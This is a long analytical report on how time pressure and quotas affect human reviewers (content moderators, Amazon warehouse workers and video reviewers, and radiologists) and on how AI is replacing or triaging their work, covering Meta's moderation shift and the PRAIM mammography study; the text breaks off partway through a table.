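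Over time, the moderators condensed long guidelines into short personal lists of dos and don'ts, which covered the clearest violations. Chatterjee and colleagues identify four processes behind their judgements: spotting patterns, relying on personal perception, sharing knowledge with colleagues, and finding ways to work faster. They conclude that the decisions depend more on plausibility than on consistency. A moderator under pressure looks for an answer that seems reasonable and moves on, even if someone else would treat the same post differently.

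Few moderators were in a position to object. They earned little, had limited training and worked in a country where graduates struggle to find jobs. One freelance moderator showed the researchers a message to a work group which said that people who couldn't meet the targets could leave.

Some of the damage would be fairly easy to repair. Chatterjee and colleagues suggest giving every decision the same number of steps, sorting posts into separate queues by type of violation, and putting a searchable rulebook inside the tool. These changes don't require a lower quota, though the researchers also want more realistic targets.

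### How far the interviews reach

Sixteen interviews can show that something happens and why, but not how often. Moderators who agree to talk to researchers may be unhappier than their colleagues, or more confident. They may also work differently while sharing a screen with a researcher, but people usually become more careful when watched, so the shortcuts are, if anything, likely to be more common in private. The larger problem is that the researchers did not count wrong decisions or compare moderators on high and low quotas, so they could not separate the effect of the quota from those of poor training, low pay and badly designed software.

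Other accounts describe similar pressure, though they come from organisations with their own views. UNI Global Union's *The People Behind the Screens*, published in 2025 by an international federation of trade unions, draws on a survey of 206 moderators and interviews with more than 40 workers in six countries. A moderator in Tunisia said the daily video target had more than doubled in a year. Many moderators reported watching videos at double or triple speed, and at one site they had to follow two streams at once. Some said productivity bonuses made up as much as half of their pay.

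UNI Global Union recruits and campaigns on behalf of these workers, and the report argues for unions and limits on quotas, so its examples may come from the worst workplaces. Some platforms offer a tool that blurs disturbing images to protect moderators. Workers often turned it off, accepting more distress to meet their targets, because they couldn't see enough detail to label images precisely and their scores fell when they used it. Even if the report's examples are unrepresentative, that choice is hard to explain except by time pressure.

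The Aapti Institute's report with GIZ relies on more than 35 expert interviews and three group discussions, which included labour organisers, journalists and researchers as well as workers. One expert described a limit of 50 seconds per task. Another said that content moderators could not skip items, which would prevent them from leaving the hard ones for someone else. The Aapti Institute cites both the Indian study and the UNI report, so its agreement with them is only partly independent.

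Earlier fieldwork in India found similar conditions. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Within and Without* describes 38 interviews with moderators, contractors, unions and others, and reports that workers had targets for both quality and quantity and often had to decide within a few seconds. There is therefore good evidence that tight quotas exist, but the size of their effect on mistakes is not well established.

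### The missing measurement

No public study seems to have measured how moderators' error rates change when their quota changes. Chatterjee and colleagues say there is little data on whether working conditions affect decisions. Yet the companies have nearly everything they need to find out, because their software records how long each decision takes and their auditors record which decisions were wrong. An analyst could compare error rates before and after a change in the quota, as long as the mix of posts and the auditors' standards stayed the same.

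Comparing slow decisions with fast ones would be misleading, because moderators spend longer on hard posts and also get more of them wrong. Slow decisions could look worse even if extra time always helped. *HateBuffer* (2025) tested tools that soften hateful comments before a moderator reads them. Two groups, one with paraphrased comments and one that could reveal the original text, took longer than the others, but accuracy was between 75% and 80% in every group. The groups were doing different tasks and nobody was hurrying them, so the experiment doesn't show whether a quota causes errors.

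The closest real-world evidence comes from patent offices. Patent examiners have a set number of hours for each application, and a promotion can reduce those hours. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a theoretical paper on reviewing AI output, cites research which found that after such promotions, examiners searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid. The examiners were under this pressure for far longer than a laboratory session. A promotion also changes other things, such as an examiner's seniority, but greater experience ought to improve decisions.

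The patent examiners became more lenient, whereas some of the Indian moderators removed too much. Haste may explain both findings if it pushes people towards whichever decision takes the least work. An examiner has to find a reason to reject an application, so granting it is quicker. For a moderator, removing a post is quicker, because the removal button takes two steps and the de-ranking menu takes four. This explanation would also match the laboratory experiments, in which hurried people tended to keep whatever answer was already in front of them. If so, an organisation could predict the direction of its reviewers' mistakes by measuring how long each option takes.

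### Replacing the moderators

The largest platforms are now handing much of this work to AI. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (March 2026) announced a gradual move to more advanced AI systems, which it said would cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, up from about 80 languages. People would still write the rules, test the systems and make some decisions with serious consequences, such as the final ruling on a user's appeal against losing an account.

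Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, reported in June that AI was already doing half of Meta's content review. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report, says Meta wants to raise that share to more than 90% for certain kinds of content by the end of the year. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* adds that the change should save the company billions of dollars a year and that contractors have already lost jobs. Meta denies that cost is the reason and says the language models do the work better.

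Meta's main evidence comes from its latest tests, in which it says AI systems enforcing the rules made on average 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more actual violations. Some results for particular kinds of content are stronger. In March it said that a system for detecting adult sexual solicitation caught more than twice as much violating content as people did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Another system found 5,000 attempted login scams a day that no review team had caught.

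Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, recounts criticisms that some Meta employees made to the Guardian for an article of 25 November. They said that the AI often misses nuance, especially in languages other than English, and takes down posts that should stay up. Some of the remaining teams have half or two-thirds of their former staff. One employee tried to contact several teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed. Employees also said that users have more trouble getting a wrong decision corrected. Meta replied with its test results and pointed out that users can appeal.

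Meta's averages and the employees' complaints could both be accurate. Suppose human moderators make 100 mistakes, 90 in widely spoken languages and ten in all the others. If the AI makes 20% fewer mistakes in the first group and 50% more in the second, it makes 72 and 15. The total falls by 13%, to 87, but speakers of the less common languages get a much worse service. These figures are invented. Results for each language would show whether something like this is happening.

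TikTok has been cutting its moderation staff too. *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported in July that the company had dismissed staff in Singapore, and cited reports of cuts in Malaysia, Indonesia and elsewhere. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) reported in August that dismissals by the two companies in Ireland and Spain affected hundreds of workers. The companies were relying more on AI but also moving some of the work elsewhere, so AI has not taken over every lost job. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports that some of the dismissed workers are contesting the cuts.

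### Whether the comparison is fair

Meta's comparison is fair if the only alternative to AI is the existing human moderation. A platform has to handle an enormous number of posts on a limited budget, and users are better off with whichever system makes fewer harmful mistakes. It would be odd to keep a worse system because people could have done better under conditions the company was never going to provide.

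However, the comparison is a weak test of what human review can achieve, because the companies and their contractors decided how long moderators had for each post, how much training they received and how many steps each decision took. If moderators like those in India are the benchmark, the AI has outperformed people who couldn't do the job properly under those conditions.

By a rough calculation, a few more seconds per post might close the gap. Under Lijo's search formula, a moderator needs about 0.14 × k more seconds per post to cut misses by 13%, where k is the average time to find a problem. If k is 20 seconds, that is 2.8 seconds per post, which would mean lowering the quota from 1,500 posts to about 1,310. If k is 60 seconds, the quota would have to fall to about 1,045. The formula covers only problems that a longer look would reveal, so it doesn't apply when a moderator doesn't know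 the slang or the rule is vague. Better AI may have its greatest advantage in those cases.

The meaning of the 13% figure also depends on which humans the AI was compared with. Meta says it compares the AI's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and switches to the AI only when it consistently does better than the current methods. One reading is that Meta treats the experienced reviewers' decisions as the correct answers and ordinary moderation as the standard the AI must beat. Without the ordinary moderators' error rate and time per item, nobody outside the company can tell how high that standard was. A 13% reduction could mean that the error rate fell from 20% to 17.4%, or from 2% to 1.74%.

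The AI may also have learned from rushed decisions, since The Decoder reports that Meta trains its models on past decisions by human reviewers. A model trained on millions of decisions can average out random slips, such as a tired moderator pressing the wrong button, and become more accurate than the reviewers, but it can't average out a habit that most of them shared. If moderators regularly deleted highlighted words without reading the sentence, the model would learn to do the same. And if auditors accepted those deletions, the model's deletions would be counted as correct in tests.

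A better test would give the same random sample of posts to the AI, to moderators at their normal pace, and to moderators with as much time and context as they wanted. Independent experts would judge the decisions without knowing who or what had made them. Everyone needs the same sample because, once AI handles the easy posts, the remaining moderators get the hard ones, and their error rate rises even if they work as well as before. The test should also include people who review the AI's decisions. The laboratory evidence suggests that they might not improve on a strong AI, but comparing AI alone with people alone can't show whether they do.

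### What outsiders can check

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires companies to publish an indicator of their moderation accuracy and explain how they calculated it. But as Agarwal and colleagues point out, the law doesn't define accuracy or make companies declare a target in advance. Companies therefore have a lot of discretion over how they measure it. If 100 of 10,000 posts break the rules, a system that removes nothing still makes the correct decision on 99% of posts.

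A more useful report would give precision, the share of removals that were correct, and recall, the share of violating posts that the platform removed. Agarwal and colleagues note that Wei, Zufall and Jia proposed this reading of the law in 2024. Until platforms use the same definitions, readers can't rank them by their published accuracy, or tell whether a platform that replaced its moderators has become better or worse than one that kept them. Counts of removed posts, which TSPA says platforms regularly publish, don't help because they include wrongful removals.

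Successful appeals offer a partial check. Each time a platform reverses a removal because the original decision was wrong, it admits to one mistake, so the number of such reversals is a minimum for the number of wrongful removals. Some reversals have other causes, such as new evidence or goodwill. If R is the number of reversals and ε is the share with other causes, then:

wrongful removals ≥ (1 − ε) × R

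Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a platform that has promised an error rate of at most 3%, makes a million removals and reverses 47,000 of them. The reversals are 4.7% of removals, so the platform has missed its target unless more than 36% of the reversals had nothing to do with a mistake. This conclusion doesn't require auditing a sample of posts, and it holds even though the users who appeal are unusual.

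Reversals can reveal wrong decisions, but a low number of them doesn't show that the decisions were good. Users may have given up on appealing, as TSPA warns. If Meta's employees are right that mistakes have become harder to get corrected, its reversal count could fall while its wrongful removals rise.

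## Amazon warehouses: productivity rates, dismissals and camera footage

Most people in an Amazon warehouse move goods while software measures how fast they work, so they are subject to the machine's decisions rather than reviewers of them. Human review happens at two other points. A supervisor may be able to stop a warning the software has generated against a slow or idle worker. When the camera system can't determine whether a worker has put an item away correctly, a reviewer in India or Costa Rica watches the clip and decides.

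### How scans become a warning

The most detailed public account is *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP) Committee, then chaired by Senator Bernie Sanders. The staff conducted 135 interviews and collected more than 1,400 documents, photographs and videos from workers. Amazon supplied 285 documents in 18 months, so the report relies heavily on workers who chose to come forward.

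At many workstations, workers scan each item they handle, and software uses the scans to measure their speed in two ways. A worker's rate is the number of items they process per hour. Their takt time, a manufacturing term, is the number of seconds between scans. Targets vary by building and job. Workers reported rates of up to 350 items an hour for putting goods on shelves, which Amazon calls stowing, and 600 for sealing small packages by machine. At 600 an hour, a worker seals a package every six seconds, or 5,400 in a ten-hour shift with an hour's break.

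A worker can meet one of these targets and miss the other. One manager's screen showed a rate of 250 items an hour and a takt time of 12 seconds for stowers. At 12 seconds each, 250 items take 50 minutes. Another worker told the committee that pauses count towards the average time between scans. If so, a stower who spends the other ten minutes of the hour on a jammed machine or a trip to the toilet meets the hourly rate but averages 14.4 seconds an item and misses the takt target.

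The software also tracks inactivity. In 2024 Amazon told the committee that "unknown idle time" accrues when a worker is logged off for a total of at least 30 minutes without a valid reason, or is logged on but inactive. "Time off task" applies to workers with more than an hour of unknown idle time in a shift. Under a stricter rule that Amazon described in 2020, time off task began after five minutes without a scan.

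Amazon compares each worker's weekly performance with that of others doing the same job in the same building. The slowest 5% may face discipline if they have worked there for at least 160 hours. In 2020 the system flagged workers in this group only if they were also working at half the expected rate or less. The committee could not establish whether that condition still applied.

The condition matters because a ranking always puts somebody last. If everyone worked equally fast and luck decided the weekly order, each worker would have a 46% chance of landing in the bottom 5% at least once in 12 weeks. If everyone worked faster, the same number of people would still be at the bottom. A minimum rate protects those who are only slightly slower than their colleagues.

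Before issuing a warning for idle time, a manager may hold what Amazon calls a "seek to understand" conversation. On 22 December 2023, a worker at a warehouse in DuPont, Washington, accumulated 48 minutes of unknown idle time between 7.30 a.m. and 12.10 p.m. The worker said they had needed the toilet several times. The manager excused 14 minutes, recorded as the time spent walking there and back, and issued a first written warning for the other 34.

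The manager's check changed the machine's figure but not the outcome. The manager evidently had some discretion and enough information to estimate the walking time, but the time spent in the toilet still counted against the worker. Further warnings can lead to dismissal, though Amazon says few workers lose their jobs through its speed-related process.

### The Baltimore letter

An earlier account gave supervisors a much smaller role. On 4 September 2018, a lawyer for Amazon wrote to the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that handles complaints about unfair labour practices, in a case about a worker fired from a Baltimore warehouse. The lawyer said Amazon's system automatically generated warnings and terminations "without input from supervisors", as CBS News reported after The Verge published the letter in 2019.

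Amazon fired about 300 full-time workers at the warehouse for inefficiency between August 2017 and September 2018. *No Robo Bosses Act* (SmarterArticles, 2026), a commentary on automated management, puts the full-time staff at about 2,500, which would mean 12% were fired. CBS News puts the share at roughly 10%. If many people joined and left during that period, more than 2,500 would have worked there in total, and both percentages would overstate an individual's risk of being fired.

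Amazon denied that software fired anyone. It told The Verge that supervisors could override the process, according to extracts published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. It also said that it retrained workers who fell short, and changed its rates only when more than 75% of the workers at a facility were meeting their goals. KUOW, a Seattle public radio station, reported that managers could stop a warning if the worker's answer satisfied them. According to the letter, the system automatically fired the worker after several warnings.

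The lawyer's account and Amazon's denial are hard to reconcile completely, but a system could issue warnings by default and still let a supervisor stop them. Amazon also had reason to emphasize that no manager singled the worker out when it was defending a firing, and that managers are in charge when reporters asked about firing by algorithm.

An optional override is weaker than a human in the loop, because the warning goes out if a busy supervisor does nothing. Mandatory approval would require the supervisor to act, though a hurried one might simply accept the proposed warning.

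### How often supervisors step in

Nobody appears to have published how often Amazon's supervisors override its warnings. The rate cannot be inferred from the 300 dismissals, because they are the cases in which nobody stopped the process. The spreadsheet containing the DuPont case has the same gap, because it lists disciplinary actions and so would leave out a worker whose manager accepted the whole explanation.

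Managers don't always withdraw a warning when a worker has a good explanation. A former stower in Michigan told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, that he received a written warning for about four minutes of time off task. He said he had felt unwell and gone for medicine and to the toilet at the end of his break. He explained this to a manager, who did not withdraw the warning. Four minutes is far below the thresholds Amazon later gave the Senate committee, though the rules may have been different when he was warned.

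Supervisors have their own targets, which could make them reluctant to excuse workers. In several warehouses, junior managers had to audit the slowest workers every shift and urge them to speed up. One manager called the audits "part of our non-negotiables every day". If a warehouse missed its productivity goals, managers had to explain why to site and regional leaders. The Senate HELP Committee did not report a limit on overrides, so any pressure to let warnings stand was probably indirect.

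One hint about how managers use their discretion comes from early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when Amazon paused discipline for slow work and quality errors. An internal team noticed that managers then wrote up more workers for behaviour, attendance and safety. The committee took this as a sign of a focus on discipline. But the pandemic also brought new safety rules and disrupted attendance, so managers may simply have had more to write up.

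Delay makes a wrong warning harder to correct, because few people can remember why they stopped for eight minutes on a particular day. Some workers said managers asked about idle time days or weeks afterwards, and Amazon's records included two cases in which more than ten days passed before the worker heard about the consequences. One worker ran a timer on their watch and another carried a notebook so they could answer if a manager asked.

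Amazon could estimate its supervisors' catch rate from records it probably already has. Workers told the committee that conveyor belts often broke down and that the lost time could count against them. If maintenance logs show that a belt stopped for 20 minutes, any idle time charged to the workers beside it during that time is a known error. The share of these errors that supervisors removed before issuing warnings would be their catch rate for that kind of error. It would not cover harder questions, such as how much toilet time is reasonable.

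### Changing the measure instead

In June 2021, Amazon said it would average time off task over a longer period. Dave Clark, who then ran its consumer business, said this would give "more signal and less noise", according to SmarterArticles. Averaging can prevent some unfair warnings without a supervisor having to spot them. Suppose a worker is idle for 50 minutes on the day a machine breaks and for five minutes on each of the other four days. The worker would exceed a 30-minute daily limit once, but the five-day average is only 14 minutes.

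Averaging does not help someone whose good reason recurs every day, such as a medical condition that requires frequent toilet breaks. Their average stays high, and they still need a person to accept the explanation. It is also unclear how widely Amazon applied the change. The DuPont warning came two and a half years later and was based on idle time from a single morning.

### Deciding where the item went

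The second human check concerns stock. When a stower puts an item on a shelving unit, cameras record the movement and software registers where the item went. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *The eyes of Amazon* (2022) reports that when the software fails, a remote reviewer watches the footage, decides whether the stower put the item away successfully and marks its place on the unit. Amazon then uses these answers to improve the software.

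The Bureau interviewed 33 current and former Amazon employees, 21 of them video reviewers. The reviewers handled up to 8,000 videos a day, each between two seconds and two minutes long. An on-screen timer measured how long each decision took. Reviewers also had to keep their accuracy between 95% and 99.5%, and one in Bengaluru failed her probation for missing her accuracy target.

A former reviewer in India gave the Bureau a list that ranked 25 employees by average time per video. The fastest averaged 5.7 seconds and the slowest 13, and the bottom four names were in red. Like the stowers, the reviewers were ranked against each other, so someone always came last. Reviewers whose times rose too far risked retraining, discipline or losing their jobs.

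One reviewer described seven and a half hours of viewing per shift. At that length, the reported speeds imply the following:

| Average time per video | Videos per shift | Errors allowed at 95% accuracy | Errors allowed at 99.5% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 seconds (slowest on the list) | 2,077 | 104 | 10 |
| 5.7 seconds (fastest on the list) | 4,737 | 237 | 24 |
| 3.4 seconds | 8,000 | 400 | 40 |

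Even the fastest person on the list would therefore fall well short of 8,000 videos. The highest volumes probably came from teams with shorter clips or simpler questions. For instance, some reviewers checked whether warehouse workers were standing far enough apart during the pandemic, and one got a new image every six seconds or less. Unlike a quota of 1,500 social media posts, 8,000 clips could be feasible if most last only a couple of seconds and the answer is obvious.

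The Bureau did not report how many mistakes the reviewers made. It also did not explain who supplied the correct answers for their accuracy scores, so it is unclear whether the targets rewarded good judgement or agreement with another hurried reviewer. There is good evidence that the work was uncomfortable. Reviewers reported headaches, dry eyes and worsening eyesight, and some said they couldn't take enough screen breaks. One found the targets manageable but the work stressful and, above all, boring.

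Amazon disputed many of the allegations. Its spokesman, Steve Kelly, accused the reporters of choosing "a handful of anecdotes to paint a misleading picture". He said the software encouraged reviewers to take short breaks, and Amazon said employees could use the toilet whenever they needed to. The 21 interviews do not establish what was typical, but the ranked list is harder to dismiss as an anecdote.

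### Errors that never reach a reviewer

Even careful reviewers can correct only the cases they receive. Amazon told the Bureau that its algorithm was 95% accurate and that the remaining cases needed manual checks. The software probably sends people the items with low confidence scores. Some high-scoring answers will also be wrong, although Amazon's statement, taken literally, implies that every error gets a manual check. Nobody will see these errors unless Amazon also checks a random sample.

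As an invented example, suppose the software handles 95,000 of 100,000 items alone and gets 1% of them wrong, while reviewers handle the other 5,000 and get 2% wrong. The software makes 950 errors that no reviewer sees, and the reviewers make 100. Giving the reviewers twice as long might remove 50 errors. Sending them the right 500 items from the software's share could remove far more, but it is hard to know which 500 to send.

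Reviewers in this arrangement are less likely to become inattentive than people asked to approve every answer, because they see a stream of difficult cases rather than thousands of correct answers. They also have to mark where the item is, which is harder to do without looking than pressing an approval button. They can still rush or get bored, and the software could learn a habit that many reviewers share, as it might with moderators.

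Reviewers' decisions may also have affected the stowers. Two former workers told the Bureau that reviewers could report breaches of "stow etiquette", Amazon's rules for putting items away. A former supervisor in California said that many of the error reports she read came from the new camera system and included photographs, and that enough errors could lead to a written warning. Amazon denied using the system to coach workers on etiquette and said it used the cameras only to track inventory.

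If the supervisor was right, a stower could receive a warning based partly on a judgement that someone overseas made in a few seconds. A manager could correct a mistake, but the stower would have to know what to challenge. Only one of the nine stowers the Bureau interviewed knew that footage from their station could be reviewed abroad.

### When the rate itself is the problem

When a supervisor excuses one worker's idle time, the expected rate stays the same for everyone. The Senate HELP Committee found that Amazon's own researchers had questioned the company's approach to speed. In 2020 Amazon began Project Soteria, an internal study of what caused injuries. The research team found that two pandemic policies, the pause in discipline for slow work and extra time off, both lowered the risk of injury. The team asked Amazon to keep them, but senior leaders refused, citing the effect on productivity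 and on-time delivery.

Another internal team, Project Elderwand, worked out how many times per shift a worker picking items from shelves could repeat the same movements before the risk of back injury rose. It also designed a way to keep workers below that number. Amazon tested how the limit would affect customers and decided not to adopt it. In this case, people reviewed the quota with evidence and plenty of time, and those with the authority to change it chose not to.

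Amazon disputes that speed causes its workers' injuries. A different internal team attributed them to workers' "frailty", and Amazon repeatedly told the committee that this analysis was accurate. In its published reply, Amazon called the report's premise "fundamentally flawed" and said that its deliveries had become faster over five years while injury rates fell. This trend is relevant, but it doesn't show what happens when an individual worker has to move faster, because delivery can speed up when goods are stored closer to customers.

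### The French ruling on monitoring

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, treated the same kind of monitoring as a privacy issue. It inspected Amazon's French warehouses in 2019 and fined Amazon France Logistique €32 million in December 2023. Brussels Signal (2024) reported that the CNIL considered it illegal to track scanner inactivity and excessive to measure scanning speed. The CNIL also objected to Amazon keeping all the data on every worker for 31 days.

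Amazon appealed, and on 23 December 2025 the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, cut the fine to €15 million. PPC Land, a trade publication, reports that the court found three of the disputed indicators lawful. One records inactivity of more than ten consecutive minutes, and another covers the time just before and after breaks. The court agreed with the CNIL that Amazon had not justified keeping every indicator for 31 days.

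The ten-minute threshold is more lenient than a cumulative total. A worker who makes four nine-minute trips to the toilet never triggers the French indicator, but would accumulate 36 minutes under a rule that adds up the gaps. The court gave weight to the fact that the indicator did not count shorter and more frequent pauses.

The third indicator, the "stow machine gun", flags a worker who scans two items less than 1.25 seconds apart while putting them away. Amazon uses it to find handling and storage mistakes, because someone moving that fast may have made one. The court accepted that the indicator did not push workers to hurry. Employers could similarly recheck reviews of machine outputs that were completed too quickly for anyone to have looked at the case. This would catch only the most obvious rubber-stamping, since a reviewer could wait a few seconds before approving.

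### Quota laws and their enforcement

Several American states have regulated warehouse quotas. California's AB 701, passed in 2021, requires large warehouse employers to tell workers in writing how many tasks they must complete and what discipline they face if they don't. It bans quotas that leave too little time for breaks or the toilet. Workers can also request three months of their own productivity data.

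These rights may improve the first human check by giving workers information they can use to contest their figures. The worker is often the only person who knows why the scanner was idle, but cannot easily contest a figure they have never seen, especially when the target is not written down. A stower in California told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that after the law took effect, managers no longer regularly reprimanded people for falling behind. That is one person's experience, and managers could still discipline workers for other reasons.

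In June 2024, California's labour commissioner fined Amazon $5,901,700, or $100 for each of 59,017 violations at two warehouses near Los Angeles, according to 404 Media's *California Fines Amazon $6 Million for 59,017 Separate Warehouse Violations*. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Labor Commissioner Cites Amazon Nearly $6 Million* (2024) reports that Amazon argued it did not need a quota system because it compared workers with their peers. This defence is weak because a worker who can lose their job for being among the slowest has a quota in practice. They can't know that quota in advance, since it depends on how fast everyone else works.

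Amazon appealed the citation and said it had no fixed quotas. The appeal was awaiting a hearing in 2024, and no outcome appears to have been made public. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that the commissioner had issued $7.8 million in penalties under the law since September 2023, and this citation accounted for about three-quarters of that total.

Penalties elsewhere have been much smaller. The Minnesota Department of Labor and Industry (2024) announced a $10,500 penalty for Amazon's Shakopee warehouse for ergonomic hazards and a breach of the state's warehouse law. Amazon contested the penalty. Washington issued the first citations under its quota law in April 2025, fining a Safeway distribution centre a little over $26,000. The Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Warehouse quota violations result in fines for Auburn distribution center* (2025) describes how Safeway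 often tracked toilet visits and rest breaks to the minute to enforce quotas that kept changing.

There is little sign of new penalties against Amazon under these laws in 2026. In October a coalition of unions and community groups asked New York's labour department to investigate safety violations at the company, according to *Coalition Demands New York Department of Labor Investigate Amazon Safety Violations* (2026), published by the Teamsters, a union that organises Amazon workers. The request is an allegation, not an official finding.

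From July 2027, a separate California law will require a person to corroborate some automated dismissals. The warehouse quota laws do not require anyone to review a warning, and they do not cover the video reviewers in India and Costa Rica. Amazon and local law still determine how much time those reviewers have for each clip.

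## Scans sorted by AI before a radiologist reads them

Radiologists are much freer than Amazon's video reviewers to decide how long to spend on each scan. Software seldom sets how many scans they must read in an hour. Their pace depends mainly on how many scans are waiting, how soon other doctors need the results and, in the United States, how employers calculate their pay. AI now sorts or marks many scans before a radiologist opens them, which can change how long the radiologist spends on each.

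### What sets a radiologist's pace

*Workload for radiologists during on-call hours* (Bruls and Kwee, 2020) measures radiology work at a large Dutch hospital at night, at weekends and on holidays. It uses relative value units, which weight each type of exam by the time, complexity and resources it involves. The total for January rose from 6,187 units in 2006 to 24,584 in 2020 because doctors ordered far more CT scans. The hospital added no radiology staff to these shifts, so each person had about four times as much work.

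Many American employers tie radiologists' salaries to similar units. Parikh and Lexa (2026), in *Radiologist burnout*, write that as payments for scans have fallen, radiologists have felt pressure to complete more units to maintain their income. The units don't reflect how complex a case is, so a radiologist who spends longer on a difficult scan may earn less per hour.

In Britain the pressure comes more from a shortage of staff. The country needs another 2,300 radiologists just to meet current demand, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR* (2026). Obaro, Plumb and colleagues (2019), in *Computed tomographic colonography*, describe requirements to report many scans quickly to shorten waits and clear backlogs. They acknowledge that these requirements have a purpose, since an imperfect reading is better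 for the patient than none.

### Volume, speed and missed findings

*Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate* (Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues, 2024) looked for a link between errors and the number of scans a radiologist read in a shift. It studied 16 specialists in brain and spine imaging at an American teaching hospital. Whenever one of them was on duty, a computer selected three scans at random for them to recheck. These rechecks and later corrections to reports revealed 643 errors between 2014 and 2020.

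The rate of known errors was 1.34 per 1,000 scans on shifts of up to 19 scans and 3.03 on shifts of 67 to 90 scans, or 2.3 times as high. A nine-hour shift allows 28 minutes per scan for 19 scans and six to eight minutes per scan for 67 to 90.

The exact ratio is uncertain, partly because the researchers chose the dividing lines that best separated the error rates. They also didn't account for how difficult the scans were. Busy shifts may well have included more simple scans, in which case the comparison understates the effect of volume. The rate fell to 2.07 on shifts of 91 scans or more, but there were too few such shifts to show a real decline.

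Ivanovic and colleagues recommend limiting shifts to 19 to 26 scans. They note that British guidelines from 2012 suggest at most six CT or MRI scans an hour, including no more than two complex ones, and that Japanese guidelines from 2022 suggest at most four. The American College of Radiology has issued no official limit. The British and Japanese figures are professional advice, unlike the legal cap on cervical smears.

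Obaro and colleagues found that detection rates fell over the course of a day in CT colonography, in which a radiologist searches a scan of the bowel for cancer and for growths called polyps. They examined 5,191 scans read by seven radiologists at two British hospitals. Further tests confirmed polyps or cancer in 12.3% of patients whose scan was the radiologist's first of the day, compared with 7.6% of those whose scan was the fifth or later.

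Haste can't fully explain this decline. At one hospital, radiologists' average time per scan fell from about 20 minutes to 16 as the day went on, but at the other it stayed constant. Detection fell consistently at both, which suggests that tired reviewers can miss more even when they spend the same time on each item. However, if radiologists read the most urgent scans first, patients with polyps may have been more common early in the day, which could account for some of the decline. The researchers recommend at least 20 minutes per scan and a break after four.

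Radiologists who spent longer on normal scans found more polyps, but there were only seven of them, so other differences between them could explain this. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* describes a study that found no link between reporting speed and errors. CT reports with discrepancies had taken an average of 25.8 minutes, compared with 25.0 for other reports. The study included only 27 of these CT exams and 30 X-rays. Difficult scans also take longer and produce more errors, which could hide any harm from working quickly.

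Radiologists probably miss more findings on complex scans when they have more scans to read. The effect may be much smaller for simple images. Obaro and colleagues say radiologists may be able to read these quickly with little loss of accuracy.

### A normal tag and a safety net

Breast screening is an obvious use for triage because most images show no sign of cancer. In Germany's national programme for women aged 50 to 69, two radiologists independently read each woman's four mammograms (breast X-rays). If either sees something suspicious, they discuss it with a senior radiologist at a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman for more tests.

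*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women screened in this programme at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. For each exam, the 119 radiologists chose whether to use their normal software or a viewer with an AI system called Vara MG. An exam counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two readers used the AI viewer, which put 260,739 women in the AI group and 201,079 in the control group.

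The AI system gives each exam a suspicion score from 0 to 1 and shows radiologists a result only when the score is very low or very high. It tags the least suspicious exams, nearly 60% of the total, as "normal", and radiologists can see this tag in their worklist before they open the images.

For the most suspicious 1.5% of exams, the viewer shows no AI result at first. If the radiologist judges the exam unsuspicious, a "safety net" alert marks the suspicious area and prompts them to look again. They can accept or reject the suggestion. The remaining exams have no AI result.

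The safety net checks the radiologist's decision, reversing the usual human-in-the-loop arrangement, but the radiologist still has the final say. Radiologists saw 2,233 of its alerts and accepted 1,077, just under half. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. It will take years of follow-up to learn how many of the rejected alerts pointed to real cancers.

With AI support, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI support and 38.3 without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that has not invaded the surrounding tissue. Some of these would never have harmed the woman, so finding them is not always a benefit.

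These results depend on a statistical correction, because the radiologists didn't choose their software at random. Some read the normal-tagged exams in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the others, partly because the usual software had better tools for examining suspicious images. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by giving the most weight to the kinds of exams that radiologists were about equally likely to read with or without AI.

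Before the correction, the AI group had 6.4 cancers and 44.5 recalls per 1,000 women, while the control group had 6.0 and 38.4. The finding that AI did not increase recalls therefore depends on the correction. The researchers tested their method on a placebo comparison, where they expected no effect, and found almost none. That is reassuring, but a randomised trial would give stronger evidence.

### Sixteen seconds

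Radiologists using the AI viewer spent a median of 16 seconds on exams tagged normal, 30 seconds on exams with no AI result and 99 seconds on safety-net exams. The mean for normal-tagged exams was 39 seconds because some took much longer. The 16-second median is less than the time the Indian content moderators had for each post, though nobody imposed a limit on the radiologists.

One interpretation is that the radiologists sensibly spent their time where they were most likely to find cancer. Of the 154,891 normal-tagged exams in the AI group, only 20 led to a cancer diagnosis. At an average of 39 seconds each, one radiologist would need about 1,680 hours to read these exams, or 84 hours for each cancer found. The other exams took 67 seconds on average, which works out to 1.2 hours for each cancer found.

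The other interpretation is that the check had become a formality. Radiologists saw the tag before the images, and could open a list of only normal-tagged exams to read them faster. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the automation bias the tag creates may be useful, because it could discourage unnecessary recalls. But the same bias could lead a radiologist to overlook a cancer.

The control group offers a way to compare these interpretations. The software also scored those exams, but its results did not appear in the viewers radiologists used for reporting.

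| Exams that the AI classified as normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Number of exams | 154,891 | 107,164 |
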